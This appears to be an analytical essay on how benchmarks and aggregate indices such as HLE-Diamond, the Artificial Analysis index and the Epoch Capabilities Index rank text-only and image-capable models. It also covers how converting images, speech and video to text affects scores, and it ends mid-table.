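On HLE-Diamond, the share of questions with images, q, is 0.272. Counting unreadable questions as wrong sets a text-only model's accuracy on image questions to zero. Scoring every model on only the common subset, the questions they can all read, sets q to zero.

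Imagine two models that both get 60% of the text questions right. One accepts images and also gets 60% of the image questions right. The other is text-only and gets 10% of them right by blind answering. These figures are illustrative, not measurements. The image-capable model's score is:

0.728 × 60 + 0.272 × 60 = 60.0

The text-only model's score is:

0.728 × 60 + 0.272 × 10 = 46.4

The models are equally good at the questions both can read, so the 13.6-point difference between their scores comes entirely from the image questions.

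Now suppose the text-only model gets 70% of the text questions right. Its overall score rises to 53.7, which is still 6.3 points behind the image-capable model. It would need to get about 78.7% of the text questions right to draw level. On the common subset, however, it leads by 10 points, 70 to 60. The ranking reverses because the common subset excludes the 272 questions that gave the image-capable model its whole advantage.

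The result also depends on which version of the test an evaluator uses. The table assumes that on both HLE and HLE-Diamond, the image-capable model scores 60% on all questions, while the text-only model scores 70% on text questions and 10% on image questions.

| Treatment of the image questions | Image-capable model, either test | Text-only model, HLE | Text-only model, HLE-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
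| Leave the text-only model out | 60.0 | No score | No score |
| Score only the text questions | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Count them as wrong | 60.0 | 60.4 | 51.0 |
| Send the text that remains | 60.0 | 61.8 | 53.7 |

On the original HLE, the text-only model is ahead under every rule that gives it a score, by 10 points on the text questions alone and by less than 2 points under the other two rules. On HLE-Diamond, it is well behind under two of those three rules. The two columns differ only in the share of questions with images, which is 13.7% in the original HLE and 27.2% in HLE-Diamond.

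By the same formula, a model that trails on image questions can make up for it by leading on text questions by q ÷ (1 − q) times that gap. This ratio is about 0.16 for HLE and 0.37 for HLE-Diamond. In the example, the text-only model trails by 50 points on image questions, so it needs to lead by 7.9 points on text questions in HLE and 18.7 points in HLE-Diamond.

A text-only model that answers every text question correctly and gets 10% of the image questions right can score only 75.5% on HLE-Diamond. Once an image-capable competitor passes that score, the text-only model cannot catch up by improving its reasoning about text.

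### Why neither ranking is simply the right one

A larger test would not resolve the disagreement between the two rankings in the HLE-Diamond example. The 6.3-point gap on the 1,000 questions and the 10-point gap on the 728 text questions are both already outside the usual margin of error. More questions of the same kind would only make each ranking more certain, because the two rankings correctly measure different things.

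The common subset gives the right ranking for someone who will send the models only text, because the images that make up 27.2% of the full test's weight are irrelevant to them. The full set is better for someone whose work resembles the whole exam, including the images. An engineer who mostly asks about technical drawings would want images to count for far more than 27.2%, and the text-only model might not be worth considering.

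There is no reason to think that the share of image questions in either test matches what people in general need. The 342 images in HLE reflect what contributors submitted and reviewers accepted. The organisers chose questions because they were difficult and had clear answers, not to represent the mix of files that users upload. HLE-Diamond's higher share came from a further round of selection. An evaluator who uses the overall score accepts the weight each test gives to image questions, whether or not it suits the evaluator's purpose.

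The common subset gives every model the same input, which arguably makes it the fairer choice for comparing reasoning. The case for it is weaker when comparing the models as a whole, because accepting and interpreting images is itself an ability, and often an expensive one to develop. Leaving that ability out of an overall comparison gives it a weight of zero, which is no more neutral than a weight of 27.2%.

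The example also assumes that the image-capable model does equally well on text and images. Scale AI's early results give this some support. Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental scored 5.19% on the full preview set, in which 13% of the questions had images, and 4.89% on the text questions. The formula then gives about 7% on the image questions. For the four other models named on both leaderboards, it gives between 4% and 6%, which is close to their text scores. But these models got nearly everything wrong, so the results are weak evidence about models that now get half or more of the questions right.

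More recent evidence suggests that images may be harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, and found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That test is very different from HLE, where an image question may be difficult because of the chemistry rather than the picture. Still, 60% on image questions may be too generous. If the image-capable model got only 40% of them right, its HLE-Diamond score would fall to 54.6, barely ahead of the text-only model's 53.7. It would lose its lead if it got fewer than about 37% right.

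Errors in the official answers could also affect the ranking. *HLE-Verified* (2026) points out that people who reduce HLE to one accuracy figure assume such errors are few and evenly spread. If the errors were more common among the image questions, an image-capable model would lose points for correct answers, and its measured advantage would be too small. An evaluator who used only the text questions would avoid these errors, but would still depend on the official text answers being right.

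Evaluators could avoid many of these difficulties by publishing accuracy on text questions and image questions separately, along with the number of each. Readers could then weight the two as they liked. Artificial Analysis publishes separate HLE-Diamond results for reasoning and knowledge, but each half may contain both text and image questions, so these results don't show how much of a score came from images. An overall score of 46.4 could belong to a text-only model that gets 60% of text questions right or to an image-capable one that gets 46.4% of everything right, and someone who works only with text would be much better off with the text-only model.

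## How do overall indices rank models with different coverage?

A benchmark's weight in an overall index limits how much that benchmark can change the total score. A text-only model that loses 13.6 points on HLE-Diamond, as in the example above, might drop several places in the overall ranking or none, depending on that weight, how close its rivals' scores are, and how the index handles a model with no result on a benchmark.

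### A fixed weighted average

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average with the same weights for every model. Artificial Analysis introduced the current version, 5.0.1, in November 2026. The index has nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluations and their weight in the index | Extra input for models that accept images |
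|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | An image-viewing tool in AA-Briefcase, page images in GDP.pdf |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | None listed |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% | None listed |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | The images for 272 HLE-Diamond questions |

In AA-Briefcase, the model works on tasks from simulated business projects with thousands of source files and must produce finished documents. In the coding and science evaluations, it mostly writes code or types commands, and in AA-Omniscience it answers factual questions.

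Mistral Large 4 shows how the average works. In *AA Intelligence Index*, Raschka calculates its category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general questions. Their mean is 26.05, and the official total was 26.0. The total doesn't show that the model's best category score is more than three times its worst.

Artificial Analysis describes the index as mainly text-based and in English, and it reports visual reasoning and speech input separately. Its *AI Model Evaluations* lists two visual tests that don't count towards the index: MMMU-Pro and VIALS-AA, which has questions about scientific images.

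The ability to process video or sound therefore doesn't raise a model's score. In its launch article on Gemini 4 Argon, Artificial Analysis listed text, images, video and speech as inputs, a fuller list than the one on its model page. Argon scored 53 on the version of the index then in use, as did GPT-6 Astra, which accepts neither video nor audio. Equal scores are reasonable on an index of language tasks, but the two models are not interchangeable for someone who needs to process recorded meetings.

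### What "identical conditions" means

On HLE-Diamond, some models receive a diagram while others receive only the question about it. On AA-Briefcase, only models that accept images get the tool for viewing them. Artificial Analysis says in its methodology that it tests all models "under identical conditions", with consistent prompts, settings and grading criteria, but taken literally, this isn't true of either evaluation.

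The phrase makes more sense as a promise to apply the same rules to every model, even where the rules lead to different tests. The rules can also lead to different settings. Artificial Analysis sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 0 for models that don't reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another value. It also lets each reasoning model write as much as its developer allows, so the maximum answer length varies.

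A stricter approach is to give every model the same input. Artificial Analysis used to do this with Humanity's Last Exam by leaving out the image questions "for comparability across models".

There is a good case for the looser promise. People who pay for an image-capable model will send it images, so a test that withheld them would measure a worse product than the one on sale. But Artificial Analysis doesn't count everything customers get. On GDP.pdf, it avoids developers' own document-upload features because it considers them part of the product rather than the model. Under these rules, a model gets credit for accepting images but not for its developer's PDF-processing software. Another evaluator could reasonably decide both questions differently.

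Evaluations that give extra input to image-capable models make up 30% of the index in version 5.0, down from 35% in version 4.3. Version 5.0 replaced the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam with a set that includes images, but it also halved the weight of GDP.pdf and removed GDPval-AA, another evaluation with an image-viewing tool.

### How far image questions can move a model

HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the index, so a gap of 13.6 points on it becomes 1.36 index points. More generally, since 27.2% of the questions have images:

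index effect = 0.10 × 0.272 × gap in accuracy on image questions

In the example, the gap on image questions was 50 points. The largest possible effect is 2.72 index points, if one model got every image question right and the other got every one wrong.

Whether 1.36 points matters depends on how close the neighboring models' scores are. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* scores the leader at 65. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62 based on its 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. It lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. The gaps between successive models in this top five are about 3, 2, 1 and 2 points.

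A loss of 1.36 points would drop Carbon below Opus 5.5. It might also close one of the 2-point gaps, because the published scores are rounded to whole numbers and a gap of 2 can really be little more than 1. Fable 5.2 would still lead after such a loss. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between top models is shrinking, so effects of this size will probably determine more rankings in future.

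None of the leading models currently takes this loss, since they all accept images. It matters more lower in the ranking. When version 5.0 came out, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, tied at 32 as the best models with released weights. If one of two tied models were text-only, it would probably be the better of the two at text.

Other choices move the index by as much or more. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of its evaluations and updated a fourth. Most scores moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. So the image questions could plausibly affect a text-only model's score more than a change of graders affects a typical model's.

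The choice of evaluations affects overall rankings more than the inputs each model supports. Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 in September, but when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 of its index a month later, Astra scored 57 and Argon 50. The inputs the two models support don't explain this change.

A model's effort setting, which controls how long it reasons, can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum. Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that lowering Fable 5.2's effort one step below the maximum is enough to leave it tied with its closest rivals at 62.

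The launch of version 5.0 also shows how to check whether images could explain a large change. The best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer had announced but not yet released its weights, scored 37%, while Opus 5.5 scored 68%. That difference accounts for 3.1 of the 12 points, and the image questions can account for at most 2.72. Terminal-Bench-Science, which has no image-viewing tool, accounts for another 3.75. HLE-Diamond's images therefore cannot explain most of the gap, whether or not Kimi accepts images.

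A text-only model may lose more than the 1.36 points, because it could also score lower on GDP.pdf, which has a weight of 5%. GDP.pdf's main score counts an attempt only if the answer meets every criterion, so missing one figure that appears only in a chart can make an otherwise complete answer fail. But even the best model passed only 33% of attempts in October, so losing all those passes would lower its index score by 1.65 points.

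AA-Briefcase could matter more because it makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis grades it partly by comparing two models' documents for better analysis or a more professional look, then combines everything into an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. It converts the rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so 100 Elo points add 0.75 points to the index. A text-only model would have to lose about 180 Elo points from lacking the viewing tool to match the effect of the HLE-Diamond images.

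A loss that large is possible but not obvious. The model's workspace includes Tesseract, a program that extracts text from images, so a text-only model can still read the words in a screenshot. But it can't see when a label covers half the chart on a slide it has made. Running one image-capable model with and without the viewing tool would measure the difference directly.

### A statistical model that tolerates missing results

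Unlike a weighted average, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, doesn't need a result for every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks, most of which any given model need not have been tested on. Epoch AI estimates how hard the benchmarks are using the results of models tested on several of them.

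Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which testing organisations use to compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has an ability, C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score(m, b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards zero as ability decreases. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with ability.

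Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but an evaluator learns little from it about models far above or below that level.

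The scale has no natural zero or maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on this scale.

Fitting the formula means finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the available scores. A missing result counts neither for nor against a model, so the formula can be fitted to very incomplete data. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802, so about 80% of the results were missing.

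### How taking an image test can lower a score

The same tolerance can put a text-only model ahead of an equally capable model that accepts images. Suppose two models each take four text benchmarks, all with difficulty 150 and slope 0.1, and score 73.1% on every one. The formula gives both an ability of 160.

One of them also accepts images, so it takes two image benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope. It is weaker at these and scores 50%, which on their own would suggest an ability of 150. The fit has to choose one ability to explain all six results. Because the benchmarks are alike, the best predicted score (by least squares) is simply the average:

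(4 × 73.1 + 2 × 50) ÷ 6 = 65.4%

A score of 65.4% corresponds to an ability of 156.4. The text-only model never took the image benchmarks, so it stays at 160.

| Results in the calculation | Image-capable model | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Text benchmarks only | 160.0 | 160.0 |
| Every result that exists | 156.4 | 160.0 |
| The same, with zeros for the text-only model's image benchmarks | 156.4 | 149.5 |

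In the second row, the text-only model leads by 3.6 points, although it is no better at text and can't do the image tasks. That lead is larger than GPT-6 Astra's 2-point lead over Fable 5.1. Entering zeros for the two missing results would put the text-only model almost 7 points behind.

This simplified calculation treats the difficulties and slopes as known. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method that would give slightly different numbers and a range of plausible values around each, but the direction would be the same.

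Accepting images doesn't by itself lower a model's score. The fit estimates an image benchmark's difficulty from the results of the models that took it, so if they all do poorly, it rates the benchmark as hard and doesn't lower their ability estimates. A model loses points only if it does worse on images than other models of similar general ability, and it gains points if it does better. In the example, a score of 88% on the two image benchmarks would have raised the image-capable model to nearly 163.

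Ho and colleagues found a real case of this pattern. On GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, Google's Gemini models did better than expected from their overall abilities, and several Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The researchers call this weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different skills.

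They also cite Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, who analyzed nearly the same data and found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly general ability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

A Claude model with a GeoBench result is therefore in the same position as the image-capable model in the example. It probably loses much less than 3.6 points, since GeoBench is one of dozens of benchmarks rather than a third of the total. But the loss depends on how many image benchmarks Epoch AI happens to have for that model, a number nobody chose as a weight.

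### The assumptions behind the Epoch index

The main assumption in Ho and colleagues' method is that one number can capture a model's capabilities. They write that this is "of course not the case", but they adopted it because almost nobody had tried combining benchmarks in this way and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would work.

The predictions worked fairly well. On average, they accounted for about 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. This is good evidence that most benchmarks in the collection measure something in common. It is weaker evidence about image benchmarks, because the researchers think the collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

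The fit also assumes that the reason a result is missing doesn't matter. That would be reasonable if evaluators skipped benchmarks at random, but a text-only model has no image results because it can't accept images. Coverage is also patchier for smaller models because Epoch AI gives priority to leading ones, as a team member explains in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

The two assumptions depend on each other. If a single ability determined every score, it wouldn't matter which benchmarks a model had skipped, because any reasonable selection would give the same result, apart from noise. Missing image results distort an index only to the extent that skill with images differs from skill with text. The GeoBench results suggest that it does differ, at least between developers.

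Epoch AI acknowledges the related problem that developers may report only the benchmarks that make a model look good. It tries to limit this by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish results whatever the outcome. Neither measure fills the gaps caused by missing modalities, because independent testers can't run image benchmarks on a text-only model.

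Epoch AI also requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and its current method counts only scores between 10% and 90% towards the four. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count towards its index score, including those near zero. If an outside leaderboard ran a text-only model on an image benchmark and recorded a near-zero score, that result could lower the model's index score, as in the last row of the table.

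The index gives each model an uncertainty range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of plausible values, but this range doesn't account for the missing skill. A text-only model with many consistent text results could have a narrow range, because the method uses those results to estimate a general ability that includes images.

Ho and colleagues suggest statistical models with several abilities as future work. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries a model with four abilities, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. If one of the abilities in such a model were estimated mainly from image benchmarks, a text-only AI model's level of that ability would be almost unknown. This would make a single ranking harder to produce, but it would reflect the evidence correctly.

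### Separate rankings for each modality

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, avoids the problem by not combining modalities. Visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings and keeps separate rankings for text prompts, for prompts that include images, and for models that generate images or video.

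Every model in the text ranking receives the whole prompt, so the ranking works like a common subset. A text-only model doesn't appear in the ranking for prompts with images. Neither ranking needs a rule for missing results, and adding image support to a model doesn't change its position in the text ranking.

The drawback is that someone who uses both text and images has to decide how to weigh two separate rankings. There is no obvious way to average the ratings, because each one measures a model only against the others in the same ranking. A model rated 1,400 for text and 1,300 for images isn't necessarily worse at images. Ratings like these also don't fit into the Epoch index, which requires scores between 0 and 1. Epoch AI left out Arena's web development ranking for this reason.

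Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work such as law and finance, has published a multimodal index alongside its main one, so a text-only model can appear in the main ranking without a result on image tasks. Each index averages results from several kinds of work. If a model ranks third on one and seventh on the other, the gap may be due to its vision or to other differences in the tasks. Vals AI also makes indices for particular subjects, such as the science index that Mowshowitz lists among the results OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra.

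Epoch AI also scores models by subject. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with Fable 5.1's 167 for software engineering. Astra therefore trails by 3 points in software engineering despite leading by 2 overall. A similar index for vision would show whether image results contributed to a model's overall score. Epoch AI gives a model a subject score only if it has scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that subject. A text-only model would normally have no vision score under this rule, which seems right.

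### Putting limits on an incomplete score

According to Raschka, Artificial Analysis sometimes publishes an estimated total while an evaluation is still pending, and Raschka's gallery of model designs copies that estimate. In early November 2026, only 15 of the gallery's 110 entries had a total for version 5.0 of the index. Raschka marks the rest as not available and sorts them to the bottom of the ranking, where a hurried reader could mistake a missing score for a bad one.

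For a weighted average, it is easy to work out how much a missing result could matter. Let w be the share of the weight that is missing, and s the model's average on the rest, with both written as numbers between 0 and 1. If the model would have scored zero on the missing part, its total is (1 − w)s. If it would have scored 100%, its total is (1 − w)s + w. The true total must be somewhere between:

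(1 − w)s ≤ total ≤ (1 − w)s + w

The distance between the limits is w, regardless of how good the model is. The table applies this to the Artificial Analysis weights for a model that averages 60% across every test it has taken.

| Missing part | Share of the index | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond's image questions | 2.72% | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 57.0 | 62.0 |
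| All of HLE-Diamond | 10% | 54.0 | 64.0 |
| AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond | 30% | 42.0 | 72.0 |

Even in the first row, the model could rank above Gemini 4 Carbon (60) or below Claude Opus 5.5 (59). In the last row, it could be anywhere from first place to far outside the leading group.

The usual ways of handling a missing part each give one value within these limits. Counting the missing part as wrong gives the lowest total. Leaving it out and scaling up the other weights gives s, and assumes that the model would have done as well on the missing part as on the rest. For a text-only model and a set of image questions, this assumption almost certainly overstates what the model can do, but it may be a fair guess at how well the model would reason about the same questions if someone could put them fully into words.

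An evaluator who knows how comparable models scored on the missing benchmark can use narrower limits. If none scored below 30% or above 70% on HLE-Diamond, it is reasonable to assume this one wouldn't either. The limits in the third row then become 57 and 61, a range of 4 points instead of 10. This assumption requires the models to be truly comparable, and image-capable models are a poor guide to how a text-only model would do on images.

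The limits can also be enough to rank two models without guessing the missing result. Suppose one model has a complete total of 60 and another has no GDP.pdf score. The second model is certainly behind if it averages less than 57.9 on the other evaluations, and certainly ahead if it averages more than 63.2. Between those figures, the order depends on the missing GDP.pdf score.

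## Can pictures, sound and video be turned into text so that every model takes the same test?

An evaluator can sometimes avoid gaps in its results by converting the whole test into text. Software can extract the words from a PDF, a person or a model can describe a photograph, and a transcriber can write out a recording. A text-only model can then take the full test, and every model receives the same words.

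Converting pictures, sound or video to text gives a fair test of reasoning when the text contains everything needed for the answer but doesn't give away part of it. For example, a question about how to cook the mushroom in a photograph becomes much easier if the caption names the mushroom.

| Original | Text version | What usually survives | What conversion often loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Extracted text | Words, numbers, footnotes | Charts, drawings, the position of text on the page |
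| Photograph | Caption | The main objects and actions | Exact positions, details the writer didn't mention |
| Speech | Transcript | The words and their order | Tone of voice, pauses, background sounds |
| Video | Captions and a transcript | Main events, dialogue | Timing, movement between the described moments |
| Grid puzzle | Rows of digits or symbols | The content of every cell | The visible shape of the pattern |

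### The same facts as text, as an image and as speech

The simplest experiments keep the facts the same and change only their form. Li and Shi (2026), in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, invented facts about nonsense objects so that no model could know them beforehand. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 up to 48 facts on a page, either as plain text or as an image of the same text, and asked for one number. In a harder version, the model had to find and add six numbers. A separate test compared text with synthesised speech, using the smaller model Qwen2.5-Omni.

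| Task | Model | Text | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one fact among 48 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | Image of text, 100% |
| Find one fact among 48 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | Image of text, 100% |
| Add six numbers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | Image of text, 99% |
| Add six numbers | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.5% | Image of text, 100% |
| Recall a fact | Qwen2.5-Omni | 96% | Robotic speech, 83% |
| Recall a fact | Qwen2.5-Omni | 96% | Clear speech, 100% |

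For legible text, the image caused almost no loss. The test could have detected a loss, because accuracy at finding a fact among 48 fell to 25% when Li and Shi shrank and blurred the image. Claude did better with the image than with plain text. Its mistakes with plain text were small arithmetic errors, and Li and Shi suggest that reading from an image led it to write out the numbers before adding them. Claude ran without extended thinking, so the advantage might disappear at a higher effort setting.

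The speech test used only 24 facts, so each was worth about 4 points, and text and clear speech differed by only one answer. The robotic voice lowered the score by three answers, probably because it was hard to understand. The model correctly transcribed only 71% of those clips. An evaluator who turns a written test into speech with a poor synthesiser may therefore blame the model for errors caused by the voice.

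Weaker models may lose more performance when text is shown to them as an image. Li and Shi cite VISTA-Bench, which tested more than 20 open models on both plain text and images of text. Most did clearly worse on the images, but the strongest showed almost no gap.

A model that can read text in an image may still use it differently from plain text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested models on passages that conflicted with other information. The models transcribed images of the passages almost perfectly but relied on them differently than on the same passages in plain text. Highlighting the words that contained the answer also changed the results substantially. Equal scores on simple reading questions are therefore weak evidence that a model will treat images and plain text alike when a passage conflicts with other information.

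### When pictures replace words

Photographs and drawings lower scores more than images of text do. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) took 1,516 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and replaced words such as "cards" and "gas tank" with pictures of those things. All 42 models did worse, losing between 4.2 and 47.4 points, with an average loss of 19.6. Models that reason before answering lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5.

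Two further checks help explain the loss in accuracy. Adding blank white images to the original text changed accuracy by no more than a point, so longer inputs weren't the problem. The loss was much smaller when each picture showed the printed word instead of the object, so most of the original loss came from difficulty recognising what the pictures showed.

Some of the loss may also be due to the pictures themselves. Two people asked to pick the intended word for each picture from a set of options were right 92% and 89% of the time, so a few pictures were ambiguous. The size of the loss also depended on how the questions were selected. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly as text. When they rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini as the filter, the loss for Gemini 3 Flash rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, although the order of the nine models they retested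 stayed the same.

Given these results, an evaluator who converts pictures into words only for text-only models would be giving them an easier test than the other models get, perhaps 10 points easier for reasoning models. To compare reasoning, the evaluator has to give the text version to every model, including those that accept images.

Changing from pictures to sound can also change a model's answers. In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) gave three small models the same multiple-choice items as sounds and as images, and the models often answered the two versions differently. The items came from *XModBench* (2025), which also gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the sound of a didgeridoo when the options were words but chose the wrong instrument when they were pictures.

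### Text recognition and the two versions of GDP.pdf

Documents are the most common candidates for conversion because much of their content is already text. GDP.pdf, the test of long professional documents that counts for 5% of the Artificial Analysis index, exists in two versions with different inputs. In its version, Surge AI, the data company that created the test, sends the original PDF to each developer's API. As Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) explain in *GDP.pdf*, this makes the developer's own document processing part of what the test measures.

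Artificial Analysis extracts the text from all 4,592 pages itself with a program called LiteParse, using text recognition for scanned pages. Every model gets this text, and models that accept images also get page images, normally at 150 dots per inch.

When a long document exceeds an API's limits, Artificial Analysis lowers the resolution of the page pictures to as little as 72 dots per inch. If the API restricts the number of images, Artificial Analysis combines two to four pages into one picture. If the document still has too many pages, the pictures cover only the first part of it, and if no pictures fit, the model receives the text alone. Two image-capable models can therefore receive the same page at different sizes, and one may receive no picture of it.

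How much a text-only model loses depends on the task. One task asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and a footnote changes one company's date, which removes that company from the list. Text extraction keeps the footnote, so a text-only model has the information it needs. Another task includes a property report with the word "PENDING" in the column for registration dates. The models in Garre and colleagues' first round of tests wrongly took the word to mean that the sale prices were uncertain. That mistake is even easier to make if the extracted text runs the columns together.

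Other tasks depend on things that text recognition can't extract. A floor plan uses small symbols for light fittings, and an engineering datasheet may give a value only as a point on a curve. Surge AI describes an insurance task in which models had to check whether a house was inside a storm's hail zone on a map and look for damage in photographs. Text recognition might recover the map's street names, but not the edge of the hail zone or the damage in the photographs.

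A text-only model may lose fewer passes under Artificial Analysis' rules than these examples suggest, because it can't fall behind on a task that every other model also fails. Garre and colleagues found that floor plans and other spatial tasks were among the hardest even for models that received the whole PDF.

Published scores on both versions are available for three models. The first column of scores comes from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the second from Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard.

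| Model | Artificial Analysis: extracted text and page images | Surge AI: original PDF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.2% | 27.6% |

The three models rank in the same order on both versions, and each model's score differs by 1.0 to 2.5 points from one version to the other. But the two versions also use different models as judges, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the input. Artificial Analysis warns that the results are not directly comparable. All three models also accept images, so the table doesn't show how a text-only model would do.

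The warning matters because the leading scores are close. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page lists Gemini 4 Neon first with 33.4%, while Surge AI's leaderboard lists OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol first with 35%. Someone who combined the two lists would rank GPT-6.1 Sol higher because of a 1.6-point gap, which is smaller than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores.

Surge AI's version is closer to what happens when a customer uploads a file. Garre and colleagues argue that cleaned-up inputs remove much of what makes real PDFs difficult, and they have a good case, since an insurance adjuster, for example, doesn't receive tables that have already been extracted. Artificial Analysis' version is better for comparing the models apart from the software around them.

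### Captions in place of images

Writing a caption takes much more judgement than extracting text from a page. The writer has to decide which details matter, often without knowing what someone will later ask.

*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tested how replacing images with captions affects models' answers to questions about why characters in picture stories act as they do. In one story, a woman at a formal dinner reaches for her phone, apparently out of curiosity. Later images show family photographs on the screen, which suggests that she is lonely. Models normally received the images and a written account of the story so far. In the text-only condition, they received the written account with captions instead of the images.

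A question can have several correct answers. Exact match gives credit only if the model selects all of them and nothing else, while F1 gives partial credit for overlap.

| Model | Exact match, images | Exact match, captions | F1, images | F1, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 39.2% | 5.9% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.7% | 13.6% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 32.7% | 26.7% | 49.1% | 48.4% |
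| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.9% | 30.6% | 55.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.3% | 8.5% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| o4-mini | 26.6% | 23.5% | 53.1% | 52.2% |
| Nemotron Nano | 8.4% | 8.5% | 38.1% | 42.0% |

The eighth model, Phi-3.5-Vision, couldn't process the longest stories with images, so its overall scores cover different questions.

Exact match fell by 1.3 points for Grok and 33.3 points for Phi-4, which dropped from first place to last. An evaluator who ranked these models using the captioned version would see almost no sign that Phi-4 had been the best of them with images.

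F1 changed much less, and Nemotron's rose by 3.9 points. Chung and colleagues conclude that the text is often enough to find some of the right motives, while the images help a model choose the exact set. The largest losses may have a simpler cause. With images, Phi-4's exact match and F1 were nearly equal, which happens when a model mostly gives a single answer that is completely right or completely wrong. With captions, the two scores were 31 points apart, so Phi-4 had probably started to select extra answers. If so, much of the loss came from a change in how the model responded to the prompt and not from missing visual detail.

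Captions can be more useful alongside the original than in place of it. In *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026), a model answered 35% of questions about sound and video correctly. Adding accurate descriptions of the audio raised this by 13 points, but replacing the sound and video with descriptions lowered accuracy. This fits the idea that models often fail to use details they have received, and that a description can point out such details but can't include everything.

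### Rewriting the question so that it needs no image

Sometimes an image only identifies what the question is about, and an evaluator can replace it with the subject's name. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) did this for GAMUT, a test based mostly on photographs from smart glasses. A typical question shows a plate of jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. A judge model grades the answer against about 15 checks and takes off more for a false statement than for an omission.

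Chen and colleagues rewrote the questions to name their subjects, and removed the check for identifying the subject because the new wording gave away the answer. Only 7 of the 1,813 questions still needed the image, which left 1,806 for comparing the two versions.

| Model | Text-only score | Text-only rank | Score with image | Rank with image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.7 | 1 | 58.7 | 1 | 15.0 |
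| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8 | 2 | 57.9 | 2 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2 | 3 | 51.8 | 4 | 14.4 |
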